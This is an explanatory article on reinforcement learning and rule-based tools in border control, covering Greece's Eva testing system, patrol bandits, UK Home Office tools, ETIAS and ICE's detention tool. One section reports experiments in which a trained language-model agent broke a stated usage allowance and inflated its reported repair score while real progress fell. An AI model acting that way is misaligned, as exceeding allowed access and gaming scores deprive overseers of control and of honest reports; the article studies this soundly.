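# Reinforcement learning in border and migration control: safety, accountability and legitimacy

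## What these systems are and where they are used

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system to choose actions using the rewards that follow them. At a border, the system usually chooses whom to check, because officials rarely have the staff or time to check everyone. Few uses are publicly known. The best documented is Eva, which selected travellers for COVID-19 testing in Greece from 6 August to the end of October 2020. *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, an award notice from INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, describes Eva as the first national-scale reinforcement learning system used against the pandemic. Customs officers face a similar problem when they choose which containers to open, and resettlement agencies face a related one when they choose a town for a refugee family.

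### One test for every six households

In August and September 2020, Eva handled about 41,800 arrival forms a day, one per household, from 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Its designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, report in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that Greece tested 16.7% of arriving households in those months. At that rate, health workers meeting a ferry with 120 households on board would have tests for only 20 of them, and someone would have to choose which households to test.

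Greece first proposed to pick travellers for testing at random, which is common and needs no data system. Other European governments, as far as Bastani and colleagues know, used published figures for each country (cases, deaths and the share of tests that came back positive) to decide which countries' travellers faced stricter entry rules. Eva relied mainly on the test results of travellers who had landed in the previous days. It sorted arrivals into traveller types, groups that each shared one risk estimate and usually included everyone from one country. It estimated the prevalence for each type, meaning the share of the group with the infection, and then allocated the tests. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates and choose whom to test the next day.

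The parts of that loop have standard names. The objective, or reward, is the quantity that designers build a system to maximise. For Eva, this was the number of infected travellers without symptoms whom the tests caught. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect regardless of the reward, such as the number of tests available at each port. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "behavioral policy" for the rule that turns what a system observes into an action. "Selection rule" is a plainer term when the action is picking people.

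The system takes a traveller's features *x* as input, chooses an action *a* (test, or let through), and receives a reward *r*, which is 1 if the test finds an infection and 0 if it does not. The selection rule π maps each *x* to an *a*. Learning adjusts π to increase the sum of *r* over the season, within each port's supply of tests. If a traveller is not tested, there is no result, so nobody finds out whether that person was infected.

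Eva is an example of a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks one action per case based on the case's features and learns only from the result of that action. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns what each one pays only by playing it, and "contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each play. Reinforcement learning in general also covers sequences in which each action changes the situation for the next, as in steering a car. In a bandit problem, actions do not affect later cases. For example, testing a passenger on one ferry does not change who boards the next.

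The simplification seems reasonable for Eva's tests. It would not have worked when Greece used Eva's estimates to recommend countries whose travellers should show a negative test before arrival. Bastani and colleagues estimate that this requirement cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, so it did change who came. Officials took part in deciding which countries faced the requirement.

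The hard part of a bandit problem is deciding how to divide scarce tests between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means testing the people with the highest estimated risk, while exploration means testing people to learn about a group whose risk is uncertain.

A hypothetical border post has 100 tests a day and two types of traveller. Type A has produced 8 infections in 2,000 recent tests, an estimated prevalence of 4 in 1,000, and type B has produced none in 50. Pure exploitation would give all 100 tests to type A and find 0.4 infections a day on average. But 50 negative results are weak evidence. If type B's true prevalence were 10 in 1,000, 50 tests would still all be negative about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Using all 100 tests on type B would then find one infection a day on average, two and a half times as many, but a post that only exploits would never discover this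 because it would never test type B again.

Bastani and colleagues describe the same danger in the real system. If Eva had tested only the types of traveller with the highest current estimates, within a few days it would have had no recent data on many types with moderate prevalence, and prevalence could jump without warning. Eva therefore used some tests on types for which it had little data. Travellers it selected had to isolate for a day or two while a laboratory processed the sample, including those selected mostly because their results would improve an estimate.

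### Learning in use, retraining, and fixed rules

The systems often grouped together as "AI at the border" fall into three categories based on how they change after launch. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who has to approve or audit them.

- **Learning while in use.** The system alters its own estimates as results come in, and nobody signs off each alteration. Eva updated its prevalence estimates daily and its traveller types weekly.
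- **Retrained from time to time.** Staff fit a new version of the model to newer data, check it, and put it in place of the old one. Between versions, the same input gives the same output.
- **Fixed.** A model or a list of written rules stays as it is until somebody edits it.

An official who approves a fixed system is approving a particular behaviour, because a tester can run a thousand past cases through it, see who it ranks highest, and expect the same result next month. When a system learns while in use, the official is approving a procedure for changing its behaviour, and a test at launch covers only the version that existed then. An auditor who tries to find out in October why Eva selected a certain household on 20 August can do so only if someone stored the estimates as they stood that morning.

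*Automating Authority*, Statewatch's critical study of AI in European policing and border control, explains that the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after any "substantial modification". Learning after launch does not count as one if the original assessment and technical documents set out how the system would learn and change. For most systems in migration control, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so approval depends on the provider's own forecast of how the system will behave later.

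Learning in use also creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. An early mistake about a group can determine whether anyone gathers the data that would correct it, as with type B above. Retraining does not remove the loop. Gilbert and colleagues argue that when engineers repeatedly deploy a model and revise it based on the results, the machine and engineers together can amount to "human-driven RL". The loop is then slower, and each cycle passes through a person, who may or may not review it closely.

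A fixed system is not necessarily safer. The pattern a system has learned can change over time, which is called drift. Drift makes old data misleading, and a fixed system cannot detect the change. For an infection whose prevalence could spike within days, a model approved on 1 August and left unchanged until November would probably have been more dangerous than Eva. Eva's designers also met the Greek government's COVID-19 committee twice a week throughout, so people were monitoring how it changed. Daily learning seems much harder to justify for a rule that orders immigration files on a caseworker's screen, because the benefits are less clear and there would no longer be a stable system to inspect.

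### Known systems and their status in late 2026

Eva had an easy opponent in one respect. A virus does not change its route because of yesterday's tests, but smugglers change theirs because of yesterday's patrols. Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý (2014), in *Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation*, built a model of that contest, in which a defender repeatedly decides where to send patrols and learns from past apprehensions. They tried several bandit methods. One is UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which in its textbook version gives each zone *i* a score and patrols the zone with the highest:

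score of zone *i* = average catch in zone *i* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of patrols so far, *n* is the number sent to zone *i*, and the catch from each patrol is scored from 0 to 1. After 1,000 patrols, a zone patrolled 100 times gets a bonus of about 0.37, and one patrolled 10 times gets about 1.18. The formula encourages exploration by raising the scores of neglected zones. A variant, sliding-window UCB, discards old results to cope with drift. A third method, EXP3, draws the zone at random from probabilities that it keeps updating, which makes the next patrol harder to predict. Klíma and colleagues tested the methods against simulated attackers, some of whom varied their routes at random while others reacted to the defender. These simulations provide no evidence about how such a system would treat real people at a real border.

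Most of the tools that immigration authorities are known to use work differently from either of these. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests to enforcement staff which case to take up next. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator over a campaigner's freedom of information request, quotes the department's description of the tool. IPIC applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes certain conditions to produce a recommendation, and returns the results in order of priority. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. The department told the regulator that IPIC "is not trained", and the regulator accepted this.

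*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International's summary of its complaint of 18 August 2025, also describes IPIC as running on predefined business rules, though the group calls it an AI tool. Both accounts describe a fixed system. Someone could train a learning system on IPIC's record of accepted and rejected recommendations, but the Home Office's statement rules that out as of 2024. Outsiders cannot check the business rules themselves because the department has withheld some details.

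The same complaint covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in quarterly reviews of people who wear GPS tags on immigration bail. The tool produces a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag, and recommends whether to keep the tag or switch to a device that is not fitted to the body. Privacy International complains that the Home Office has not explained how the tool works.

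Another Home Office tool sorts couples who plan to marry, to help decide which marriages officials should investigate as possible shams. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* describes it as a machine-learning algorithm. If so, it was trained on past data, and it is a retrained model if it has been refitted since and a fixed model if not. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 27 October 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists both this tool and IPIC among those the UK is using or trialling.

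The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, is the hardest to classify. Once it starts, visitors who need no visa will have to apply online before travelling to 30 European countries. The chapter *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* in the law behind it provides for an algorithm that compares each application with "risk indicators", which are combinations of facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job. A central unit writes and revises the indicators, and the European Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months.

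ETIAS applies a fixed set of rules under periodic review, but the evidence used to define the risks includes its own statistics on groups with abnormal refusal rates. If an indicator brings a group more scrutiny, and more scrutiny leads to more refusals, reviewers could treat those refusals as a reason to keep the indicator, creating a feedback loop without any machine learning.

Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, from spring 2026, reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI, but how it would do so remains uncertain. The system was due to launch in the last quarter of 2026, but Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the Commission has postponed it again without naming a new date. On 17 October, Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*,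 judged a launch within the year unlikely.

| System | Where | Purpose | Kind of system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Greece | Choose which travellers to test for COVID-19 | Learned while in use | Ended in autumn 2020 |
| Patrol allocation model | Academic research | Choose where to send border patrols | Learns while in use, in simulation | Research model that Klíma and colleagues published in 2014 |
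| ETIAS | European Union | Screen visitors who need no visa | Fixed rules under periodic review; role of machine learning unsettled | Not in operation; Rowland thought a 2026 launch unlikely |
| IPIC | United Kingdom | Suggest which immigration case staff should take up next | Fixed rules, partly withheld | In use or on trial in October, according to Chiusi |
| Sham-marriage triage tool | United Kingdom | Choose which planned marriages to investigate | Trained model; unclear whether staff retrain it | In use or on trial in October, according to Chiusi |
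| Electronic Monitoring Review Tool | United Kingdom | Advise on GPS tags for people on immigration bail | Not disclosed | In use when Privacy International complained in August 2025 |

Eva is the only system here that both learned while in use and made choices about real travellers, and it stopped running six years ago. Its results are good evidence about targeted testing for an infection, but they are of little use for judging IPIC, which does not learn, or a patrol system whose targets would adapt to it.

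### Language models in casework

Some newer tools are connected to reinforcement learning through the way their models are trained. Chiusi lists, among the AI that the UK is using or trying out, tools that summarise asylum interviews and country policy information. Software of this kind usually runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Developers commonly finish that training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

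The reward in that process is a score for how good an answer is, and is unrelated to whether an asylum decision later stood up on appeal. The learning has normally stopped by the time a caseworker opens the tool. The text of the interview transcript shapes the summary but doesn't change the model's internal settings, so one case doesn't affect how the model handles the next.

Such a tool is a fixed model in the terms used above, or a retrained one if the supplier replaces it with a newer version every few months. An authority that buys one should find out which it is, because a new version can suddenly change the summaries even if nobody in the asylum office has changed a setting. The tool would also become a retrained system if the authority collected its caseworkers' corrections and the supplier trained the next version on them.

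The risks therefore differ. Eva could neglect a group of travellers and then learn nothing about them. A summarising tool makes errors in individual files. For instance, it could leave out the part of an interview in which someone describes being tortured, and a caseworker who reads only the summary will not know that it is missing.

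## Setting the objective and the limits on it

In the summer of 2020 the Greek government wanted tourists to come back without bringing a wave of infections. A computer cannot maximise that aim directly, so someone has to pick a quantity that the system can count every day. Anything left out of that quantity affects who gets tested only if someone adds it as a limit.

### What Eva counted

Eva's designers picked infections caught at the border over the whole season. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, write the problem as:

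maximise E[ Σ *T*(*x*, *e*, *t*) × *R*(*x*, *t*) ]

The sum runs over every day *t*, every port of entry *e* and every group *x* of travellers with the same details on the arrival form. *T* is the number of tests for that group at that port on that day, and *R* is the group's prevalence. Giving 200 tests to a group with a prevalence of 3 in 1,000 adds 0.6 to the total. E is the expected value, or the average over chance.

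Two constraints go with the objective:

Σ *T*(*x*, *e*, *t*) ≤ *B*(*e*, *t*), adding up the groups, for every port and day

*T*(*x*, *e*, *t*) ≤ *A*(*x*, *e*, *t*), for every group, port and day

*B* is the port's budget of tests, which Greece's Secretary General of Public Health set, and *A* is the number of people in the group who arrive. The two constraints keep a port from assigning more tests than it has or more than there are people to test, but neither protects travellers.

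Exploration is worthwhile because Eva's objective counts the infections detected over the whole season. If the designers had set Eva to maximise each day's detections separately, testing a group merely because its risk was uncertain would not have served the objective.

People also had to decide the budget *B*, which the formula takes as given. New laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to arrive, so Greece contracted with 32 existing laboratories. The designers then had to plan which laboratory would serve which port, and a good plan depended on how much money one more detected infection was worth. According to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, officials were reluctant or unable to say. The designers stopped asking and built a tool that displayed the trade-off between cost and infections found. In one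 comparison, going from 31 delivery routes to 43 raised the expected number of infections found only slightly. The officials' choice still implied something about how much a detected infection was worth, but they could see how many more infections the extra spending was expected to find.

### What the objective left out

The formula has no term for the burden on people who test negative. On average about 2 in 1,000 tested travellers were positive, so for each infection found, roughly 500 people gave a sample and most of them isolated for a day or two without being infected.

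The objective also has no term for how unevenly the tests are distributed. Because it is a simple sum, the highest-scoring plan for a single day is to test everyone in the riskiest group, then everyone in the next, until the tests run out. If two countries have risks of 3 and 2 in 1,000, this plan can test all travellers from the first and almost none from the second. Exploration reduces this unevenness slightly. In practice, the allocations that Bastani and colleagues describe covered nearly all high-risk arrivals, plus a small number of tests for every other type.

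The objective also leaves out onward transmission. An infected traveller counts as 1 whether they are going to a remote cottage or a crowded resort. The arrival form asked where in Greece people were heading, but the answers were not part of the objective. Bastani and colleagues instead combined them with Eva's estimates to map risk inside the country and help place mobile testing units.

The oddest gap in Eva's objective is that it leaves out people who never came. Greece required a negative test before arrival from some travellers, a policy known as "grey-listing", which kept some infected people at home. Under Eva's objective this is a loss, because there are fewer infections left to catch. Bastani and colleagues estimate that early grey-listing in the peak season kept out infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught. It also kept out many healthy people who would have spent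 money in Greece, and the objective leaves them out too.

Greece dealt with this by not automating grey-listing. Eva recommended grey-listing a country only when this was needed to keep the daily flow of undetected infections low enough for contact tracers to cope. An estimated prevalence of 0.5% typically started a discussion, but officials refused to make any threshold binding because they wanted room for other considerations. This division of labour seems sensible, but it means that Eva's objective describes only part of Greek border policy, and the part with the larger effect on travel went through a committee. Agencies that place refugees by their predicted chance of employment face the same question of what their measure leaves out.

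### Penalties and hard constraints

A designer who wants to put one of these missing concerns back has two main options. The first is a penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the system does something unwanted:

new reward = old reward − λ × *v*

Here *v* is 1 if the system broke the rule and 0 if it did not, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. The second option is a hard constraint, which rules out certain behaviour whatever it would earn. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

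maximise *J*(π) such that *C*ᵢ(π) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every limit *i*

*J*(π) is the expected total reward under selection rule π, *C*ᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the highest acceptable total for that cost.

A hypothetical port can test 100 travellers a day. Each day, 100 travellers arrive from country P, where prevalence is 10 in 1,000, and 400 from country Q, where it is 4 in 1,000. Without a cap, the system gives every test to P and finds 1 infection a day on average. If officials cap testing at half the travellers from any country, 50 tests go to P and find 0.5 infections, and the other 50 go to Q and find 0.2. The daily total falls by 0.3 to 0.7, which means 9 fewer detections over a 30-day month. The number of people isolating stays at 100 a day, because the cap only moves half the burden from P to Q.

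A penalty could produce the same result, but only if it is large enough. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, states the condition. If *V*ₛ is the best score available by breaking the rule and *V*꜀ is the best available by obeying it, then obeying becomes the better choice only when

λ > *V*ₛ − *V*꜀

At this port the gap is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, so officials would have to deduct more than 0.3 infections from the score on each day the system broke the cap. A deduction of 0.5 would be enough, but the gap depends on prevalence, which changes over time.

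| Prevalence in P | Infections found per day without the cap | With the cap | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 | more than 0.3 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | more than 0.8 |

If prevalence in P doubles, the penalty of 0.5 no longer works, and the system goes back to testing everyone from P. The hard cap still holds, but the system makes 0.8 fewer detections a day than it would without the cap. Which failure is worse depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to protect people from unequal treatment, it should hold even when breaking it would add the most detections. If it reflects a mild preference for spreading the burden of testing, officials may prefer that it give way in an outbreak.

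Penalties suit concerns that are matters of degree, such as the burden of isolation. Officials could also subtract a small penalty from the system's reward for every test. If they decided that finding one infection justified at most 200 tests, the penalty would be 1/200, or 0.005 infections. Testing travellers from Q, which finds an average of 0.004 infections per test, would no longer be worthwhile. The capped port would leave 50 tests unused each day, and unless somebody reserved a few tests for Q, nobody would notice if its prevalence later rose. The officials would also have to defend the figure of 200 in public, and Greek officials avoided making that kind of explicit trade-off.

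The wording of a hard constraint matters too. Gu and colleagues list several kinds, including limits on an average over time, limits that must hold with a stated probability, and limits that apply at every step. A cap on P's test rate averaged over the season would let a port test everyone from P in August and nobody in October. Eva's two constraints applied to every port on every day. Gu and colleagues also warn that loose limits may fail to protect anyone, while a limit of zero can ruin performance.

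Some limits are easy to enforce because they depend only on counts. Greek officials had the arrival forms a day ahead, so a program could have calculated half of P's arrivals in advance. A limit on the number of uninfected people sent into isolation is harder to enforce because it depends on prevalence, which the system can only estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the system can break the limit while its records show that it complied.

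### Experiments with penalties

The condition on λ assumes an ideal system that always finds the best available plan. Real systems learn by trial and error, so experiments are needed to show whether a penalty works in practice. Shen ran a set of experiments on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, acting as an agent that used software tools for tasks unrelated to borders. In one task, the model completed computing jobs and could send some of the work to an outside service, up to an allowance explicitly stated in its instructions. The software let it exceed the allowance, and doing so earned more reward than it could get by staying within the limit.

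Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward alone and another on the same reward minus 1 for any violation. In the table, a work score of 1 means the model did all the available work.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

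The model trained on task reward alone did more genuine work, but under the strict limit it did so largely by breaking the rule. Judged by output alone, the training would have looked like a success. The penalty removed most of the extra work under the strict limit, much as the cap at the hypothetical port reduced detections. It removed little when the model was allowed to use more of the service, so the model had not simply learned to hold back regardless of permission.

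The model still learned to break the rule when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations. It learned more slowly, but after 128 rounds of training it gained reward from violations in 97.9% of attempts. Penalising a model that had already learned to break the rule only partly reversed the behaviour, which is a reason to set limits from the start. In another task, which involved software repair, training on the reward alone raised the reported score almost to its maximum while actual progress on repairs declined.

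These results concern a language model that learned during training and stayed fixed during evaluation. They are evidence that rewards can teach a system to break rules it has been told about, but they provide little evidence of how often a contextual bandit at a port would do so. The language model had software tools that let it exceed its allowance, whereas a bandit like Eva only decides how to allocate tests.

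Shen could also use software to check every violation automatically, which a border authority may not be able to do. A program can count how many travellers from one country an airport tested, but it cannot easily detect that an officer humiliated one of them, and a penalty has no effect on breaches that nobody records. Even with perfect checking, about one attempt in twelve still broke the limit. If a rule must never be broken, blocking the action outside the learned part of the system is safer. Eva enforced its budget limit this way, with the allocation program removing a port from consideration once it had no tests left.

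### Data minimisation

Another kind of limit applies to the data the system may use. Data minimisation, a principle of the EU's data protection law, means asking for no more personal information than the task needs. In Eva's formula, it restricts *x*, the details that can distinguish one traveller from another.

After talks with privacy scholars, lawyers and epidemiologists, Eva's designers based its risk estimates on travellers' origin, age and gender. Bastani and colleagues mention medical records and risky behaviour as other information that might have helped. The designers left out occupation as too invasive, though it might well have predicted infection. Travellers could ask to have their data deleted.

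The designers accept that collecting less data usually reduces performance somewhat, but the loss here can't be measured because nobody collected the missing data. Hamsa Bastani later said in Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* that the team was surprised by how little data it needed, and that it did not have to ask for occupation or travel itinerary, for example. The form did ask for the traveller's plans within Greece, for contact tracing, so Bastani was presumably talking about the risk estimates.

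Even the short list included two items, age and gender, that never improved Eva's predictions beyond what country and region already gave. Bastani and colleagues think this is because one person filled in the form for a whole household, so the age and gender on it often weren't those of the infected person. Research at the time gave the designers good reason to expect both to matter, but a strict reading of data minimisation would have required reviewing the form after a few weeks and dropping whatever had not helped.

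Removing names does not make such data anonymous. Eva's designers give the example of a traveller who tests positive and is the only woman in her thirties to arrive from Gozo, in Malta, on 1 August. Anyone with the airline's passenger list could identify her. A common safeguard is to publish figures only for groups above a minimum size, but the designers could not control how many people of each kind arrived.

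Data minimisation can also conflict with the other limits. A program can enforce a cap on the test rate for travellers from P only if it has data on which travellers those are, and an auditor looking for unequal treatment needs the same data. An authority may therefore have to record a characteristic that it forbids the system to use in its predictions.

### Country of origin and nationality

Country is the most contested of Eva's inputs. It can mean where a person is travelling from or which passport they hold, and people often confuse the two. Eva used the first. A German citizen who lives in Madrid has been exposed to the infections circulating there, and their passport gives no further information about that exposure.

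Greece did use citizenship in a separate rule. It adopted the EU's "black list" of countries, and when people arrived from those countries, it refused entry to non-Greek citizens and tested every Greek citizen. Two people on the same flight could carry the same infection risk and get different treatment, presumably because a state is expected to let its own citizens come home, which may be a good reason.

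The argument for using origin is that it was the only item on the form that predicted infection. All of Eva's traveller types were countries or regions within them. Without origin, Eva would have had only age and gender, and would in effect have tested at random. Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing would have found only about 54% as many infections as Eva did in the peak season. Published national statistics were a poor substitute, since models that used them to identify high-risk countries scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting the model treat each country differently raised the score to 0.62, which is still not good.

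However, people cannot change where they come from, and most people in a "high-risk" group are not a risk. At a prevalence of 10 in 1,000, 990 of every 1,000 people tested are uninfected. Origin also tends to correlate with ethnicity, so a rule that officials justify by infection rates can seem like ethnic profiling to the people it selects.

But deleting the field would not guarantee equal treatment. Travellers from North Macedonia came through only a few Greek ports, while Germans came through many, and the ports differed widely in the share of arrivals they could test. Even if each port had selected travellers at random, the two groups would probably have faced different chances of a test.

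The argument seems to depend on how the authority learns whether it was right. Eva learned from laboratory results, which do not depend on an official's opinion of a nationality. It also discarded results after about two weeks, so a country could lose its high-risk rating quickly, and a wrong guess usually meant a day or two of isolation. In visa screening and detention, the recorded outcome is often a refusal or an arrest, which is another official's decision and may already reflect suspicion of a nationality. The consequences for the person are also much heavier. Eva's success therefore reasonably supports using recent travel origin to look for an infection, but only weakly supports using nationality to predict who will break immigration law. Whether discrimination law permits either use is a separate question.

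### The US detention tool

In the cases so far, the people who set the objective have kept to it. In the United States, however, officials changed the purpose of a risk tool while it went on producing "risk" scores. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants, adopted the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. The tool was a fixed list of scoring rules that staff edited by hand. It scored each person's danger to the public and likelihood of absconding, then recommended detention or release, or left the decision to a supervisor. Its original purpose, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), was to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed one of those risks.

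*Manipulating Risk* (2020) examines the scoring rules for ICE's risk tool, which Evans and Koulish obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. In January 2014, ICE changed the scores rather than asking whether the supervisors were wrong, and told its field offices that the new version would match their decisions more closely and need fewer overrides. ICE raised the severity of drug possession from low to medium and lowered the threshold for "moderate" risk. The tool no longer recommended release for a person with a single possession charge in the past five years. A few changes made the scoring more lenient, such as a lower severity for petty theft. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the revision on evidence of released people committing new crimes.

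The tool's working objective had thus shifted from predicting risk towards agreeing with supervisors. A learning system rewarded for agreement would probably have made the same shift by itself, with no memo to show when it happened.

In February 2015 ICE replaced many of the tool's indicators of flight risk, such as a stable home and community ties, with markers of the government's enforcement priorities, including whether the person had entered the country after 1 January 2014. The Intercept (2020) reports that, according to government records, ICE also removed the bond option that year. An ICE spokesperson quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. But Evans and Koulish, who had the tool's rules, also describe the bond option as eliminated.

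The largest change came on 5 June 2017, when ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. Reuters journalists Mica Rosenberg and Reade Levinson revealed this a year later, and the same spokesperson confirmed it. The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, so the headline that it "only" recommended detention is slightly overstated. But ICE cut those referrals by two-thirds at the same time, and the tool then recommended detention in over 90% of cases.

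Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions shortly before and after that date. This assumes that the people ICE arrested did not change overnight, so a sudden jump in outcomes must come from the software. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Reuters had reported that detention of people with no criminal history tripled, but that before-and-after count also reflects changes in whom ICE was arresting. Hausman's figure is the better guide to the software's effect, though it cannot separate the loss of the release option from ICE's changes to the flight-risk scores. Hausman also could not check whether the change affected some nationalities more, because the data did not include nationality.

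Officers kept the formal power to release people. They had overridden the old release recommendations well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. In Hausman's words, "the software change accomplished a policy change", without ICE announcing a new policy.

Restoring the option to release people might not reverse the effect of removing it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises a court motion alleging that ICE's New York office released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025, even though a 2022 settlement required it to decide each case individually.

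## How Greece's Eva system chose whom to test

Eva's objective was to catch as many infected travellers as possible. Every night at midnight, a program chose whom to test to meet that objective. It had five minutes to finish the list and send travellers their QR codes, which staff scanned at the border. According to Bastani and colleagues, the program processed 30,000 to 100,000 households a day.

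In August and September Greece averaged 5,400 tests a day across the 40 points of entry, or about 13 for every 100 of the 41,830 forms submitted each day. It tested a higher share of arriving households, 16.7%, because many people filled in a form and never travelled. The no-show rate was about 18%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, an online publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches. Eva's computing cost $17 to $25 a day, so almost all the scheme's spending went on nurses, couriers and laboratories.

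### The arrival form

One member of each household filled in the Passenger Locator Form at least 24 hours before arriving. Four answers could affect the household's estimated risk: country of origin, region, age group (ten bands) and gender (three options). The program also used the date and point of entry to match travellers with the tests available at each port.

Eva's program received pseudonymised records, in which a code replaced each name. Greek ministries kept the names, and Eva's designers never had access to the personal data.

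The program chose everyone for a day's tests at midnight because some remote ports had unreliable internet connections, and staff there could not count on receiving a new list at noon. It therefore allocated all of those tests before receiving any results from that day.

### Sorting travellers into types

The form allowed more than 500,000 combinations of region, age group and gender (17,000 × 10 × 3). In the two weeks before 1 September 2020, Eva had 67,154 test results to learn from. At the typical rate of 2 positives in 1,000, about 130 would have been positive. Most combinations had no tests, and a separate estimate for each would have been worthless.

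Eva therefore started with whole countries, about 170 in a typical fortnight, and split a country only when recent results gave a strong reason to. It used LASSO regression to find those reasons. An ordinary regression predicts an outcome from a list of features and gives each one a coefficient, a number for how far it raises or lowers the prediction. With thousands of features and few positive tests, an ordinary regression would mistake many chance patterns for real ones. LASSO adds a penalty for the total size of the coefficients, so a feature that barely improves the predictions gets a coefficient of exactly zero.

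Bastani and colleagues describe three steps, which the program repeated once a week:

1. It estimated the prevalence for each country as a whole.
2. It ran a LASSO regression that predicted each tested traveller's result from the country's estimate, the region, and the traveller's age group and gender within that country.
3. Where a region had a positive coefficient, meaning more infections than the country's estimate would suggest, it made that region a type of its own.

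If Madrid stood out, for example, the type "Spain" became two types, "Madrid" and "Spain outside Madrid".

The regression had to judge roughly 19,000 candidate features using those 130 or so positives, so it could detect only large differences. Only a handful of regions differed enough to be selected all summer, and age and gender never defined a type. The designers attribute the absence of age and gender to the household form, but the shortage of positives is probably a reason too. The regression could easily have missed a moderate difference between travellers in their twenties and those in their fifties, so Eva's types are poor evidence that age and gender made no difference to infection.

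The designers wanted to concentrate tests on risky travellers, so they created new types only for regions with unusually many infections. A traveller from a low-infection region of a high-risk country therefore got the rating of the whole country, or of the part that remained after other regions were split off.

### Estimating each type's risk

The simplest estimate of prevalence among travellers of a given type is the number of positives divided by the number of tests. Because prevalence changed over time, the program counted only 14 days of tests. Laboratories could take two days to return results, so the 14 days ended three days before each run. The run for 1 September used tests from 16 to 29 August.

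This simple estimate was very inaccurate for countries with few travellers. Bastani and colleagues found that, on the data for 1 September, it did worse on average across countries than assuming nobody was infected. Its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the typical prevalence of 0.2%. One positive result in 50 tests would have given a country an estimate of 2%, high enough to alarm officials.

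Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's own rate towards the overall rate and pulls harder when the type has few tests:

estimate = [*S* / (*S* + *n*)] × overall rate + [*n* / (*S* + *n*)] × type's own rate

*n* is the number of tests with results in the 14-day window. *S* is the prior strength, which has the same effect as adding *S* imaginary tests that came back positive at the overall rate. With *S* at 300, a type needs 300 real tests before its own results count for half of its estimate.

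Suppose the overall rate is 0.002 and the prior strength is 300. The first group has one positive in 50 tests, so its own rate is 0.02:

(300/350) × 0.002 + (50/350) × 0.02 ≈ 0.0046

The second group has 12 positives in 3,000 tests, so its own rate is 0.004:

(300/3,300) × 0.002 + (3,000/3,300) × 0.004 ≈ 0.0038

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and tests | 1 in 50 | 12 in 3,000 |
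| Own rate, per 1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Weight on own rate | 14% | 91% |
| Estimate, per 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation, per 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The formula cuts the first group's rate by more than three-quarters and hardly changes the second's. The first group still has the higher estimate, but it is much less certain. The standard deviation in the last row measures how far the true rate could typically be from the estimate. Eva tracked that uncertainty by storing a beta distribution of plausible rates for each type instead of a single number.

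One traveller's result can still change an estimate a great deal. If the first group's only positive test had been negative, its estimate would have been 1.7 in 1,000 instead of 4.6. A group with no positives never gets an estimate of zero, so the program does not treat a country as safe after a short run of negative tests.

In a traditional Bayesian analysis, an expert would choose the overall rate and the prior strength in advance. "Empirical" means that the program worked them out from the test results. The overall rate was the plain average of the types' own rates, in which a small country counted as much as Germany. The prior strength depended on how much the types differed:

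*S* = *r*(1 − *r*) / *v* − 1

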